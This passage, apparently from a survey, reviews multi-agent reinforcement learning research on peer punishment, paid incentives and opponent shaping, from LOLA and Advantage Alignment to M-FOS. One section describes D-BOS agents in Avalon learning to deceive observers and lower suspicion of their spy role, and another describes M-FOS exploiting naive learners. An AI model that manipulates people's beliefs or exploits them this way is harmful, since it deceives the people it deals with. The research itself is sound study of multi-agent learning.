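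An agent can sometimes punish another without losing reward. A tit-for-tat player, for example, retaliates by defecting, which raises its payoff by 1 in that round. But an agent that stops contributing to a public good hurts the contributors as much as the free-rider. To punish only the offender, an agent usually has to give up time or reward.

### Weak penalties can make things worse

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Defecting gained an agent 0.1 per neighbour, whatever the neighbour did. Each cooperator automatically penalised its defecting neighbours with probability 0.2 and lost reward for every penalty, so an agent could avoid this loss only by defecting itself.

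Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When each penalty reduced the punisher's own reward by 0.4, weak penalties drove cooperation almost to zero. It stayed there until the penalty reached about 0.63, then jumped to a high level. The payoffs partly explain this. A penalty that arrives one time in five must exceed 0.5 to outweigh the 0.1 gained by defecting against a cooperating neighbour. Punishing also adds an average loss of 0.08 to the 0.1 that a cooperator already loses beside each defecting neighbour. A weak penalty therefore lowers the reward for cooperating without deterring defection.

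Cooperation rose smoothly with the size of the penalty when punishing only slightly reduced the punisher's own reward. When the reduction was large, Zhao and colleagues found a range of settings in which identical populations could end up almost entirely cooperative or almost entirely defecting, depending on whether small clusters of cooperators survived the early decline. Agents inside a cluster have no defectors to punish, so they avoid this loss of reward, and a compact cluster can grow.

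### Letting the punisher keep the fine

One way around the second-order problem is to reward agents for punishing. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), each agent chooses its own move and, optionally, a move to penalise. If its partner makes the penalised move, the penalty is subtracted from the partner's reward and added to the punisher's.

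In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. If the cooperator penalises defection by 2, the defector ends up with −0.5 and the cooperator with 1.5. Two Q-learners settled on mutual cooperation after about 500 steps. The researchers then tried a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 agents, pairing them at random at each step so that they could penalise each other. More than 90% cooperated in every case.

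An agent can penalise cooperation as easily as defection. In the game with 64 agents and a penalty of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection. Around 10 cooperated while penalising cooperation, and about 4 defected while penalising cooperation. With 60 of the 64 agents cooperating, an agent that penalised cooperation would collect roughly 150 per step, against 10 for one that penalised defection, so most agents were following the rule that gave them less reward. Schmid and colleagues found no stable equilibrium in the two-player version either, and suggest that learning settled on cooperation because the agents explored less and less. Agents that kept exploring might well abandon cooperation.

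### Learning what the group punishes

A shared rule can direct punishment at harmful behaviour, which profit alone doesn't do, and it can also help agents learn. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied a foraging game with berries whose poison takes effect after a delay. A taboo on eating them, which other agents enforced by punishment, helped agents connect the berries with the harm. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, presumably because it gave them more practice.

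In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn the rules themselves. Every agent can see who punishes whom and in what situation, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. From this record, each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. The agent earns a bonus for punishing when the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50% or more, and loses twice that amount for punishing otherwise. It gets no bonus or penalty if it doesn't punish.

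They tested this in two games. In the first, 16 agents could replant a field with red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all preferred eating to planting. The second was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on removing one kind. Agents could punish each other with a beam that froze the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removed the target for another 25 steps and reduced its reward by 10.

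With the classifier and the bonus, groups collected more reward in both games, even after penalties were subtracted. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the Cleanup game, so the gain came from better-directed punishment. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record.

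The bonus rewards agreement with the group, whether or not the group's rule is good. In some runs, agents happened to plant blue berries early on, punished those who didn't, and ended up with a field of blue berries that none of them preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's return rose sharply and then fell. One explanation they offer is that agents stop seeing a behaviour once punishment has suppressed it, so the classifier forgets how to classify it. Value influence fades for much the same reason.

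### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), gives each agent a fixed rule for when and how hard to punish, and doesn't reward it for punishing. The agent learns only how to play the game, given the penalties it receives and the reward it loses when it punishes others.

The rule needs a judgement of what counts as defection. For each partner, the agent trains a network that plays the part of a hostile partner. Given what the agent sees and what everyone else is doing, the network learns which of the partner's actions would hurt the agent most. If $\sigma$ is the network's probability distribution over the partner's actions and $r^i$ is the agent's own reward, training maximises

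$$\mathbb{E}_{a^j\sim\sigma}\big[-r^i + \beta H(\sigma)\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability, and $\beta$ is the weight on it. The entropy term stops the network from putting everything on the single worst action, so lesser harms keep some probability too. Once the network has converged, the agent keeps it fixed.

An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The penalty is proportional to that probability, and the most harmful action gets the full penalty. In a public goods game with partial contributions, an agent that contributed nothing received the full penalty. One that contributed 0.1 received 79% of it, one that contributed 0.2 received 70%, and a full contributor received none.

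The network compares a partner's action with the partner's alternatives, not with its past behaviour, so repeated defection doesn't come to count as normal. But the scale is relative, so a partner gets the full penalty for its worst available action even if that action lowers the agent's reward by only 0.01. The training objective also counts only the reward at the same step, whereas value influence includes later effects.

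The remaining part of the rule decides how often to punish. The agent divides time into windows and records how often its partner defects in each. Punishment in a window counts as ineffective if defection was no rarer than in the previous window, or was close to its average over all earlier windows. There is an exception if defection was already very rare, because punishment may be what keeps it that way. The probability of punishing in window $m$ is

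$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{number of ineffective windows so far}}{m-1}$$

If punishment was ineffective in eight of ten earlier windows, the agent punishes a defection with probability 0.2. This very simple response model represents only whether punishing the partner has worked before, not how the partner learns.

### What the penalty has to be

Tang and colleagues derive the necessary penalty for the five-agent public goods game, where an agent that contributes its unit gets back 0.6. If it contributes nothing, each of the other four imposes a penalty $d$. Contributing is therefore better by

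$$0.6 - 1 + 4d$$

which is positive when $d$ exceeds 0.1. The cost of punishing others doesn't appear, because the agent's rule makes it punish free-riders whether or not it contributes itself.

Experiments only partly matched the formula. With penalties of 0.3 or more, all agents cooperated at every cost of punishing up to 1.4. With a penalty of 0.2, they cooperated only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, although according to the formula 0.2 should have been enough whatever the cost. Tang and colleagues explain that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the penalty is weak.

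The formula also assumes that all four agents always punish. If each punishes with probability $p$, the condition becomes $4pd > 0.4$. With the penalty of 0.7 from the main public goods experiment, defecting yields more reward than contributing once $p$ falls below about 0.14. A partner that kept defecting would bring $p$ below that level within about ten windows, and could then benefit from free-riding. A naive learner is unlikely to do this deliberately, but a learning-aware agent might.

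The fixed rule avoids the second-order problem but doesn't solve it. If an owner removed the rule from one of the five agents, that agent would no longer lose reward by punishing others, and at a penalty of 0.7 the remaining punishers would still deter everyone. Each owner therefore has a reason to remove the rule.

### Results in four games

Tang and colleagues tested APC in four games, with five runs each:

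- **Coins**, with two agents.
- **Snowdrift**, with four agents. Clearing a pile of snow gives every agent 6 and costs the one that clears it 4.
- **Stag Hunt**, with four agents. At least two must cooperate to catch a stag worth 10, while an agent can catch a hare worth 1 alone.
- **Foraging**, with twelve agents. Some can pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of the common berries from 3 to 1.

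The researchers set the penalty by hand for each game, from 0.4 in Stag Hunt to 2.1 in Snowdrift, to offset the gain from defecting. An agent that punished another lost as much reward as the agent it punished. If the scale of a game's rewards changed, someone would have to reset its penalty, as with a fixed token.

In each of the four games, APC either reached the highest group return or reached it faster than the other methods. The next-best method, in which agents learn to mix their rewards, learned more slowly in Coins and Snowdrift and did worse than ordinary learning in Foraging. Schmid and colleagues' penalties did worse than ordinary learning in every game except Coins. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents pursuing the added reward instead of the game's reward. In Coins, a norm-learning method with a similar added reward led both agents to punish every action, and neither learned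 to collect coins.

Another comparison removed the incentive to leave punishing to others by giving agents a separate punishment network, trained to maximise the whole group's environment reward. The method still failed in all four games, so the delay before punishment takes effect seems to be enough to make ordinary learning fail, even without free-riding.

The researchers then removed parts of APC and measured the group's environment reward:

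| | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| **Untrained network in place of the predictor** | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| **Punishing every detected defection** | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

The predictor is clearly essential. In Coins, when punishment was based on an untrained network's output, agents earned about as much as two agents would by grabbing every coin. It is less clear how the predictor handles Foraging, where forbidden berries cause harm later but the training objective counts only immediate reward.

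The adaptive probability made almost no difference, but this comparison couldn't have shown its main benefit, which is to reduce the reward agents give up to punish others. Environment reward doesn't include that loss. There is also little punishment to reduce when APC agents play each other, since they soon stop defecting. Against partners programmed always to defect, APC agents gradually stopped punishing, while agents without the adaptive probability kept punishing. That is better evidence for it, although Tang and colleagues don't report how much reward the agents saved.

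### Can a good reputation make punishing worthwhile?

People may punish wrongdoers partly because others then think better of them. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether this gain in reputation could replace a direct reward. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. *Direct* punishment let an agent punish its own partner, while *third-party* punishment let it punish an agent from a game it had not played in.

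Every agent had a public reputation score. Cooperating added 1 and defecting subtracted 1. Punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3. In some versions, agents chose their partners by these scores, so an agent with a high score would play more often. Oddly, an agent that defected and then punished another defector gained 1, the same as one that cooperated and punished nobody.

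An agent lost 10 points for punishing another agent, which lost 3. When agents got 7 points back for punishing a defector, a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even with reputation and partner choice. When they got 12 back, a net gain of 2, every population learned to cooperate. With these scores, reputation didn't make up for even a modest loss. It might if agents gained more from being chosen as partners.

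With the profitable version, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both produced the most and took the fewest episodes. But direct punishment gave the highest total reward, especially with partner choice. Dasgupta and Musolesi trace this to how agents learned whom to punish. Under direct punishment, the population spent a long early period defecting and punishing indiscriminately. The agents met so many defectors that they learned to punish only them, and they punished less as cooperation spread. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread early, so agents met fewer defectors and never fully stopped punishing cooperators. Each time they punished a cooperator, total reward fell by 13 units.

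The environment defined which punishments were just, and reputations were always complete and accurate. Agents that had to agree on rules or rely on gossip would have a harder time.

### Cooperation and total welfare

Punishment can increase cooperation while lowering the group's total reward. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* that peer punishment "destroys value twice over". A penalty that takes $\delta$ from the target and costs the punisher $\epsilon$ changes the group's total by $-(\delta+\epsilon)$, whereas a payment that costs the giver $\epsilon$ and benefits the recipient by $\delta$ changes it by $\delta-\epsilon$, which is zero for a simple transfer.

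In the example with payments and penalties of 1.5, penalties reduce the two agents' combined reward by 0.15 per round, while payments leave it unchanged. The giver still prefers penalties because its own reward is 1.35 higher per round than with payments. The recipient's reward is 1.5 lower than with payments.

The broader comparisons come from evolutionary models. In these models, more successful strategies become more common, sometimes because individuals copy others who are doing better, but individuals don't learn from their own rewards. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, simulated 50 such individuals playing a prisoner's dilemma. Some cooperators could give up 1 unit of payoff to punish defectors or, in a separate model, to reward other cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation, but reward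 usually produced higher total payoff. As penalties grew relative to what the punisher gave up, cooperation tended to rise while total payoff fell.

New defectors keep appearing at random in these populations, so the punishment never ends. Once learning agents have stopped defecting, they lose almost no reward by punishing, so the disadvantage of being a punisher should be smaller. Dasgupta and Musolesi's results suggest that this disadvantage can persist if agents keep punishing by mistake.

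Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution that funds the incentives. When reward and punishment were equally efficient, they produced the same amount of cooperation, but reward gave a positive total payoff over a much wider range of settings. When the institution had to spend 1 to deliver a reward of 0.7, total payoff peaked with only about half the population cooperating. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) proves, for a similar model, that the best incentive is either zero or close to a target given by a simple formula. It also derives conditions under which reward beats punishment for a given budget.

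Nguyen and colleagues put punishers and rewarders in the same population, on a grid of 10,000 individuals, and let an institution subsidise or fine each type. Subsidising ordinary cooperators did little, because this didn't deter defectors. Subsidising the individuals that punished or rewarded others raised both cooperation and total payoff when punishing or rewarding took little from their own payoff and changed the recipient's payoff a lot. Fining the punishers drove cooperation almost to zero, below its level with no institution.

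## How can an agent predict another's response from a model of its learning?

The response model in APC records only whether punishing a partner has worked before. An agent that models how its partner learns can also estimate the effect of a reward or penalty it has never tried.

### Imagining the other agent's next update

In the decentralised version of LIO, the method of Yang and colleagues for learning what to pay, the giver can't read the recipient's policy parameters. After each episode, it looks for the parameters that make the recipient's observed actions most probable:

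$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\sum_t \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t\mid o_t)$$

It then computes the update that a policy-gradient learner with these parameters would make after receiving rewards from the giver. Finally, it differentiates through this predicted update as if it were the real one.

To predict a recipient's response from a model of its learning, the giver must know that the recipient learns by reinforcement, what it saw, what it did and what reward it got from the environment. Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements add little, because a giver needs such information anyway to choose incentives sensibly. That is true of actions, since a giver can't reward an action it can't see. The argument is less convincing for environment rewards, because a giver could find a large enough incentive by trial and error without seeing them.

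The decentralised version solved Escape Room with two agents and with three, but it learned more slowly than ordinary LIO. An estimated policy can mislead the giver. Suppose a recipient pulls the lever 10% of the time but happens to pull it twice in the ten steps the giver has watched, so the giver estimates the rate at 20%. With the factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ from the earlier discussion of LIO, the giver then predicts a response about three times as large as the real one.

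### LOLA and its extra term

LOLA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, applies the same idea to an agent's ordinary actions. A naive learner improves its return $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ at the partner's current parameters. A LOLA agent improves its return at the parameters the partner will have after its next learning step, $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. For a small step, this is approximately

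$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

If the partner is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, then $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. This step depends on $\theta^1$, because the agent's behaviour affects which changes pay off for the partner. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

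Without the last term, this is the naive update. In that term, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how the agent's return changes with the partner's parameters, and the second derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how the agent's parameters change the direction of the partner's learning. Their product moves the agent towards behaviour that makes the partner's self-interested learning useful to the agent.

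In a prisoner's dilemma without memory, the extra term is zero. Whatever the agent does, the partner loses 1 by cooperating, so the agent can't affect which way the partner learns.

Memory changes this. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$, and in the next round the agent cooperates with probability $x$ if the partner cooperated and never if it defected. Leaving out all other moves and discounting the second round at 0.96, the parts of their returns that depend on $q$ are

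$$V^1 = 2q - 0.96\,xq, \qquad V^2 = -q + 1.92\,xq$$

At $x=0$ and $q=0.5$, raising $x$ lowers the agent's own return at a rate of 0.48, so a naive learner never starts to reciprocate. LOLA's extra term adds $2\times1.92\times\eta=3.84\eta$ to the agent's gradient, where $\eta$ is the partner's assumed step size, so a LOLA agent raises $x$ if $\eta$ is above 0.125. Once $x$ passes about 0.52, the partner gains by cooperating, and naive learning is then enough to increase cooperation.

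Over 50 training runs in the full repeated game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from play, compared with −1.98 for naive pairs. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. LOLA also helped in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Naive learners kept settling on predictable moves that their opponent could exploit, while LOLA agents nearly always converged to playing heads half the time, the game's only equilibrium.

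In a separate test, a LOLA agent got −1.28 against a naive learner, which got −1.54. Two naive learners got −1.99 each, so both agents did better when one used LOLA, and the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues then tried an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA and differentiates through the partner's LOLA update. Against a LOLA agent, it got −1.17 and its partner got −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA agents got. They took this as a sign that agents have little to gain from an arms race of ever deeper prediction. They left open whether an opponent could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient-based methods do.

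### When the model of the partner is wrong

In Coins, when LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. When they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%. The share is 50% for agents that take every coin, so estimation removed about two thirds of the improvement over that baseline.

Foerster and colleagues point out that behaviour doesn't determine a network's parameters. For example, shuffling the units inside a layer changes the parameters but leaves every action probability the same. This redundancy matters to the agent because these equivalent networks don't all learn in the same way. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA finds tit-for-tat when the policy is a simple table of probabilities but often fails to with neural networks, partly because two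 policies that behave identically can produce different LOLA updates. The paper's remedy, POLA, limits how far each update changes the players' behaviour rather than their parameters. Any network that reproduces the partner's behaviour should then serve equally well as a model of the partner.

A LOLA agent also makes a mistake about how its partner learns whenever the partner isn't naive. Two LOLA agents each expect to steer a naive learner, and neither allows for being steered. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a game to show the harm this can do. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. They move smoothly when the forces cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to make small, are

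$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x, \qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

Naive learners settle where $x+y=1$. If they start with equal forces, each ends up pedalling with a force of 0.5 and a loss of zero. With a step size of 0.1, two LOLA riders that start with equal forces each settle at a force of 2/3 and a loss of 0.44. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to respond by easing off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant" and show that it leaves both riders worse off whatever the step size.

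Letcher and colleagues compare LOLA with an older method they call LookAhead. A LookAhead agent also predicts its partner's next step, but it adapts to that step without trying to change it. This removes LOLA's arrogance but also its shaping, and LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues therefore combine the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping, which adds LOLA's shaping term to the LookAhead update with an adjustable weight. The weight falls when shaping would oppose the LookAhead update too strongly, and it shrinks towards zero near points where both players' own gradients are zero. They prove that the method converges to stable points of this kind if it starts close enough and the step size is small enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

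The agents here still model each other as naive learners, but act on that model more cautiously. *COLA* (2022) changes the model itself. It describes LOLA as inconsistent against any learner that isn't naive, and it trains a neural network to represent both players' update rules so that each rule is a correct response to the other. Like LOLA, COLA needs the partner's parameters and payoffs.

### Replacing second derivatives with advantages

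Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large networks, and estimates of them from play are noisy. *LOQA* (2024) instead assumes, as Duque and colleagues also do, that the partner favours actions with higher Q-values. The agent can then shape the partner through those values, without simulating the partner's parameter update or knowing how the partner's network learns.

Advantage Alignment, whose scoring rule is related to the Reciprocator's, simplifies this further. Duque and colleagues start from a step where the partner acted and the agent did well. To make the partner more likely to act that way again, the agent has to raise the Q-value of the partner's action. It can no longer change the reward the partner got at that step, but it can change what happens to the partner afterwards, so it should favour later actions that are good for the partner. When the agent did badly, by the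 same reasoning, it should favour later actions that are bad for the partner.

Summing over all pairs of earlier and later steps gives the scoring rule for the agent's action at step $t$:

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

Take a weight $\beta$ of 1 and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, and consider an action that costs the agent 0.5 and helps its partner by 1. If the only earlier step went well for the agent, with an advantage of +1, the sum is 0.9 and the score is

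$$-0.5 + 0.9\times0.9\times1 = 0.31$$

If that step had an advantage of −1, the score would be $-0.5-0.81=-1.31$. Learning therefore makes the helpful action more likely after good treatment and less likely after bad treatment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same reversal, in which the added term works against the partner's objective after a run of negative advantages.

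Forgiveness takes longer than under tit-for-tat. After a step of −1 followed by a step of +1, the sum is $-0.81+0.9=0.09$, and helping scores −0.42. In their implementation, Duque and colleagues replaced the discounting inside the sum with an equal weight for every earlier step, divided by the number of steps so far, because this worked better. With those weights, the bad step and the good one would cancel.

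They also prove that, if the partner's policy has a particularly simple parameterisation, LOLA's extra term can be written as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages. LOQA's term differs from theirs only by a factor of one minus the estimated probability of the partner's action. This factor shrinks when the partner becomes predictable, much as value influence does. Dropping the factor doesn't fully prevent the signal from fading, because an expected kindness from the partner also gives the agent an advantage close to zero.

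Advantage Alignment takes less computation than LOLA, but it still needs the partner's rewards. It can also mispredict the partner's response. In Escape Room, for example, a recipient that had stopped exploring wouldn't choose actions with higher Q-values more often.

### How well does Advantage Alignment work?

Duque and colleagues tested trained agents against a range of others, with ten training runs of each. In Coins, Advantage Alignment agents did about as well as LOQA agents. They cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect couldn't exploit them.

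The researchers then used a negotiation game in which two agents each bid between 0 and 5 for an item. An agent's reward is its bid times the item's value to it, divided by the sum of the bids or by 5, whichever is larger. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. If both always bid 5, they split everything and average 1.5 per item. If each bids 5 for items it values highly and 1 for the rest, they average about 2.2. PPO agents bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted agents that always defect. The researchers had made the items' values public because Advantage Alignment uses the partner's value function, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over PPO.

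The largest test of Advantage Alignment was Commons Harvest, where seven agents see only nearby pixels and share six patches of apples that can run out for good. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the next-best method 0.94. Its agents kept more patches alive for longer. The researchers followed the rules of an earlier contest and tested the best of ten training runs, so the score shows what the method can achieve rather than what a typical run would give.

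### Companies, investors and climate risk

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. The yearly probability of a damaging event, such as a drought, is

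$$P_t = \frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t} + P_0$$

where $U_t$ is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, $\mu$ sets how fast the risk grows without it, and $\lambda$ sets how effective the spending is.

The default version was not much of a dilemma. PPO agents ended up with about the same total wealth and mitigation even when investors got a very large reward for funding companies that mitigate. For a simplified version with fixed investments, there is a proof that the dilemma depends on $\lambda$, which sets how effective mitigation spending is. If spending is too ineffective, it costs the group more than it saves. If it is effective enough, a company gains by paying for it alone. The dilemma occurs in between, where the group gains from spending that no company would choose for itself. $\lambda$ was multiplied by 70 to put the full simulation in this range.

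Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth while spending the least on mitigation, and they brought the final risk down to 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows. They shared the cost between companies and spent when the risk rose, while PPO agents without a reward for mitigation spent erratically. Capital also stayed more evenly spread among the companies. Training agents on the sum of everyone's rewards stopped working well with more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment still worked with ten agents. The researchers suspect that the summed reward made it hard to tell how much each agent had contributed, which is a common problem with shared rewards.

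In the Advantage Alignment runs, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another. The PPO agents had separate parameters, because sharing hurt their results. Comparing the better version of each method is reasonable for finding the best policies. But companies that share parameters are more like copies of one learner than rivals with different owners, and this may account for some of the coordination. The original simulation had been calibrated to estimates of what limiting warming would cost. The experiments multiplied the effectiveness of spending by 70, so their results are little guide to how much real companies should spend.

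The study also offers an explanation for the method's success that has little to do with reciprocity. An agent estimates its advantages with a second network that predicts returns. While policies are improving, these predictions lag behind, so returns tend to exceed them and the sum of past advantages is positive on average. The added term then favours actions that benefit others, whatever those others have done, so a partner that gives nothing in return would presumably benefit too. If the average sum multiplied by $\beta\gamma$ equalled 1, this part of the update would be the same as training on everyone's summed rewards. The bias disappears once the predictions catch up, but by then it may have steered the agents away from mutual defection.

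### Shaping what others believe

In some games, an agent's behaviour depends mostly on what it believes about the others. In Avalon, a party game, two of the five players are secretly spies who try to sabotage the group's missions. A spy can immediately change how the others act by lowering their suspicions, without waiting for them to update their policies. This is a looser kind of shaping than the rest, because the other players act differently within a single game, but the mathematics is similar.

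Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, model each observer's belief $b$ as a set of probabilities over the agent's possible roles. After the agent takes action $a_t$, the observer updates the probability of role $z$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}^{z} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z)\,b_t^{z}}{\sum_{z'}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z')\,b_t^{z'}}$$

Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and the player does something that spies do 60% of the time and loyal players 20%. The probability that the player is a spy rises to 75%. If spies did it only 40% of the time, the probability would rise only to 67%. A spy can therefore calculate how much suspicion it would avoid by changing its policy.

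D-BOS chains several of these updates together. A separate network estimates the agent's expected reward given the resulting beliefs, and the agent adjusts its policy to bring about beliefs with higher estimates. The agent gets no reward for deception itself. If it gains by being understood, as it might with an ally, the same calculation leads it to make its role easier to guess. Sane and colleagues show that LOLA fits the same general formula, with the partner's parameters in place of beliefs and a learning step in place of Bayes' rule. A belief over a few roles contains far fewer numbers than a network has parameters, and updating it needs no second derivatives.

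They compared D-BOS with ordinary PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation, an older method that rewards an agent for hiding its role at every step. Besides Avalon, they used Rescue-the-General, a visual game with hidden teams, and a version of Coins with hidden roles. The table shows win rates in the first two games and the agent's return in Coins, with standard errors:

| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General | Coins |
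|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| Bayesian Belief Manipulation | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step ahead | 0.36 ± 0.11 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps ahead | 0.42 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.14 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps ahead | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, separate model of each observer | 0.56 ± 0.05 | – | – |
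| D-BOS, 3 steps, separate model of each observer | 0.51 ± 0.01 | – | – |

Most of the differences are within the noise. The only clear gain was in Avalon, and only when the agent estimated separately what each observer thought it could see. In the other versions, the agent used its own view in place of everyone else's, so it couldn't distinguish the people it had to deceive from those it had to reassure.

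Looking further ahead isn't always better. Sane and colleagues prove that errors in the modelled beliefs can add up with each step, and that the bound on the resulting gradient error grows with up to the square of the number of steps. The bound also grows when an observer is nearly certain of something. These results fit the drop at five steps in Rescue-the-General, where complicated images make the observers' views harder to estimate.

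The calculation assumes that the agent knows how observers update their beliefs. Sane and colleagues say observers needn't literally follow Bayes' rule, because the modelled belief is only a stand-in for what they are likely to infer. But the formula also assumes that observers know how often the agent would take each action in each role. This is more plausible in these experiments than elsewhere, since all the players share one policy network and train together. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested D-BOS against unfamiliar opponents.

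They also left out LOLA and Advantage Alignment, saying both would take too much computation in visual games. This reason is weak for Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had already run with seven agents on raw pixels. The results therefore don't show whether modelling beliefs works better than modelling values.

LOLA, Advantage Alignment and decentralised LIO all use some information about the other agent at each update. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs this information only during a training stage. In that stage, a network learns to update an agent's policy from its record of play, by training against copies of itself, naive learners and players with fixed habits. After training, the network uses the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. In tournaments across five games,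 it had the best average score, ahead of methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters.

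## Can an agent learn how others respond from experience alone?

An agent can watch its partner learn even if it can't calculate the partner's next update. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't credit a payment in Escape Room for a benefit that comes in a later episode, but it could if training treated both as parts of one longer episode.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built an agent on this idea in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. They describe shaping as a *meta-game*, in which each step is a complete episode of the ordinary game. After each step the partner updates its policy, and the agent chooses the policy it will play next. After $M$ steps a fresh partner takes over, and the agent adjusts its own parameters to increase its total return over the whole sequence:

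$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} J^i(\phi^i_m,\phi^{-i}_m)$$

Here $\phi^i_m$ and $\phi^{-i}_m$ are the policies of the agent and its partner in episode $m$, and $J^i$ is the agent's return in that episode.

Suppose an agent rewards its partner for cooperating in the first of 20 episodes, which lowers the agent's own return by 5. The partner then cooperates more, which raises the agent's return by 1 in each of the other 19 episodes. Training on single episodes credits this behaviour only with the loss of 5, while training on the meta-game, which counts the return from all 20 episodes, credits it with a net gain of 14. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if the partner's learning rule stays the same, its learning is part of how the environment changes, so ordinary single-agent methods apply. The agent's policy comes to reflect how the partner responds, without an explicit model of those responses.

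### M-FOS and Shaper

M-FOS, Lu and colleagues' agent, played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in sequences of 100 partner updates. A neural network took both players' latest policies, five probabilities each, and produced the agent's next policy. The researchers trained the network with PPO and, separately, with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the best. They reported whichever method did better.

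M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner cooperated often, then alternated between outright defection and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough. The naive learner never fully adapted to these switches, because each update took it only part of the way to its best response.

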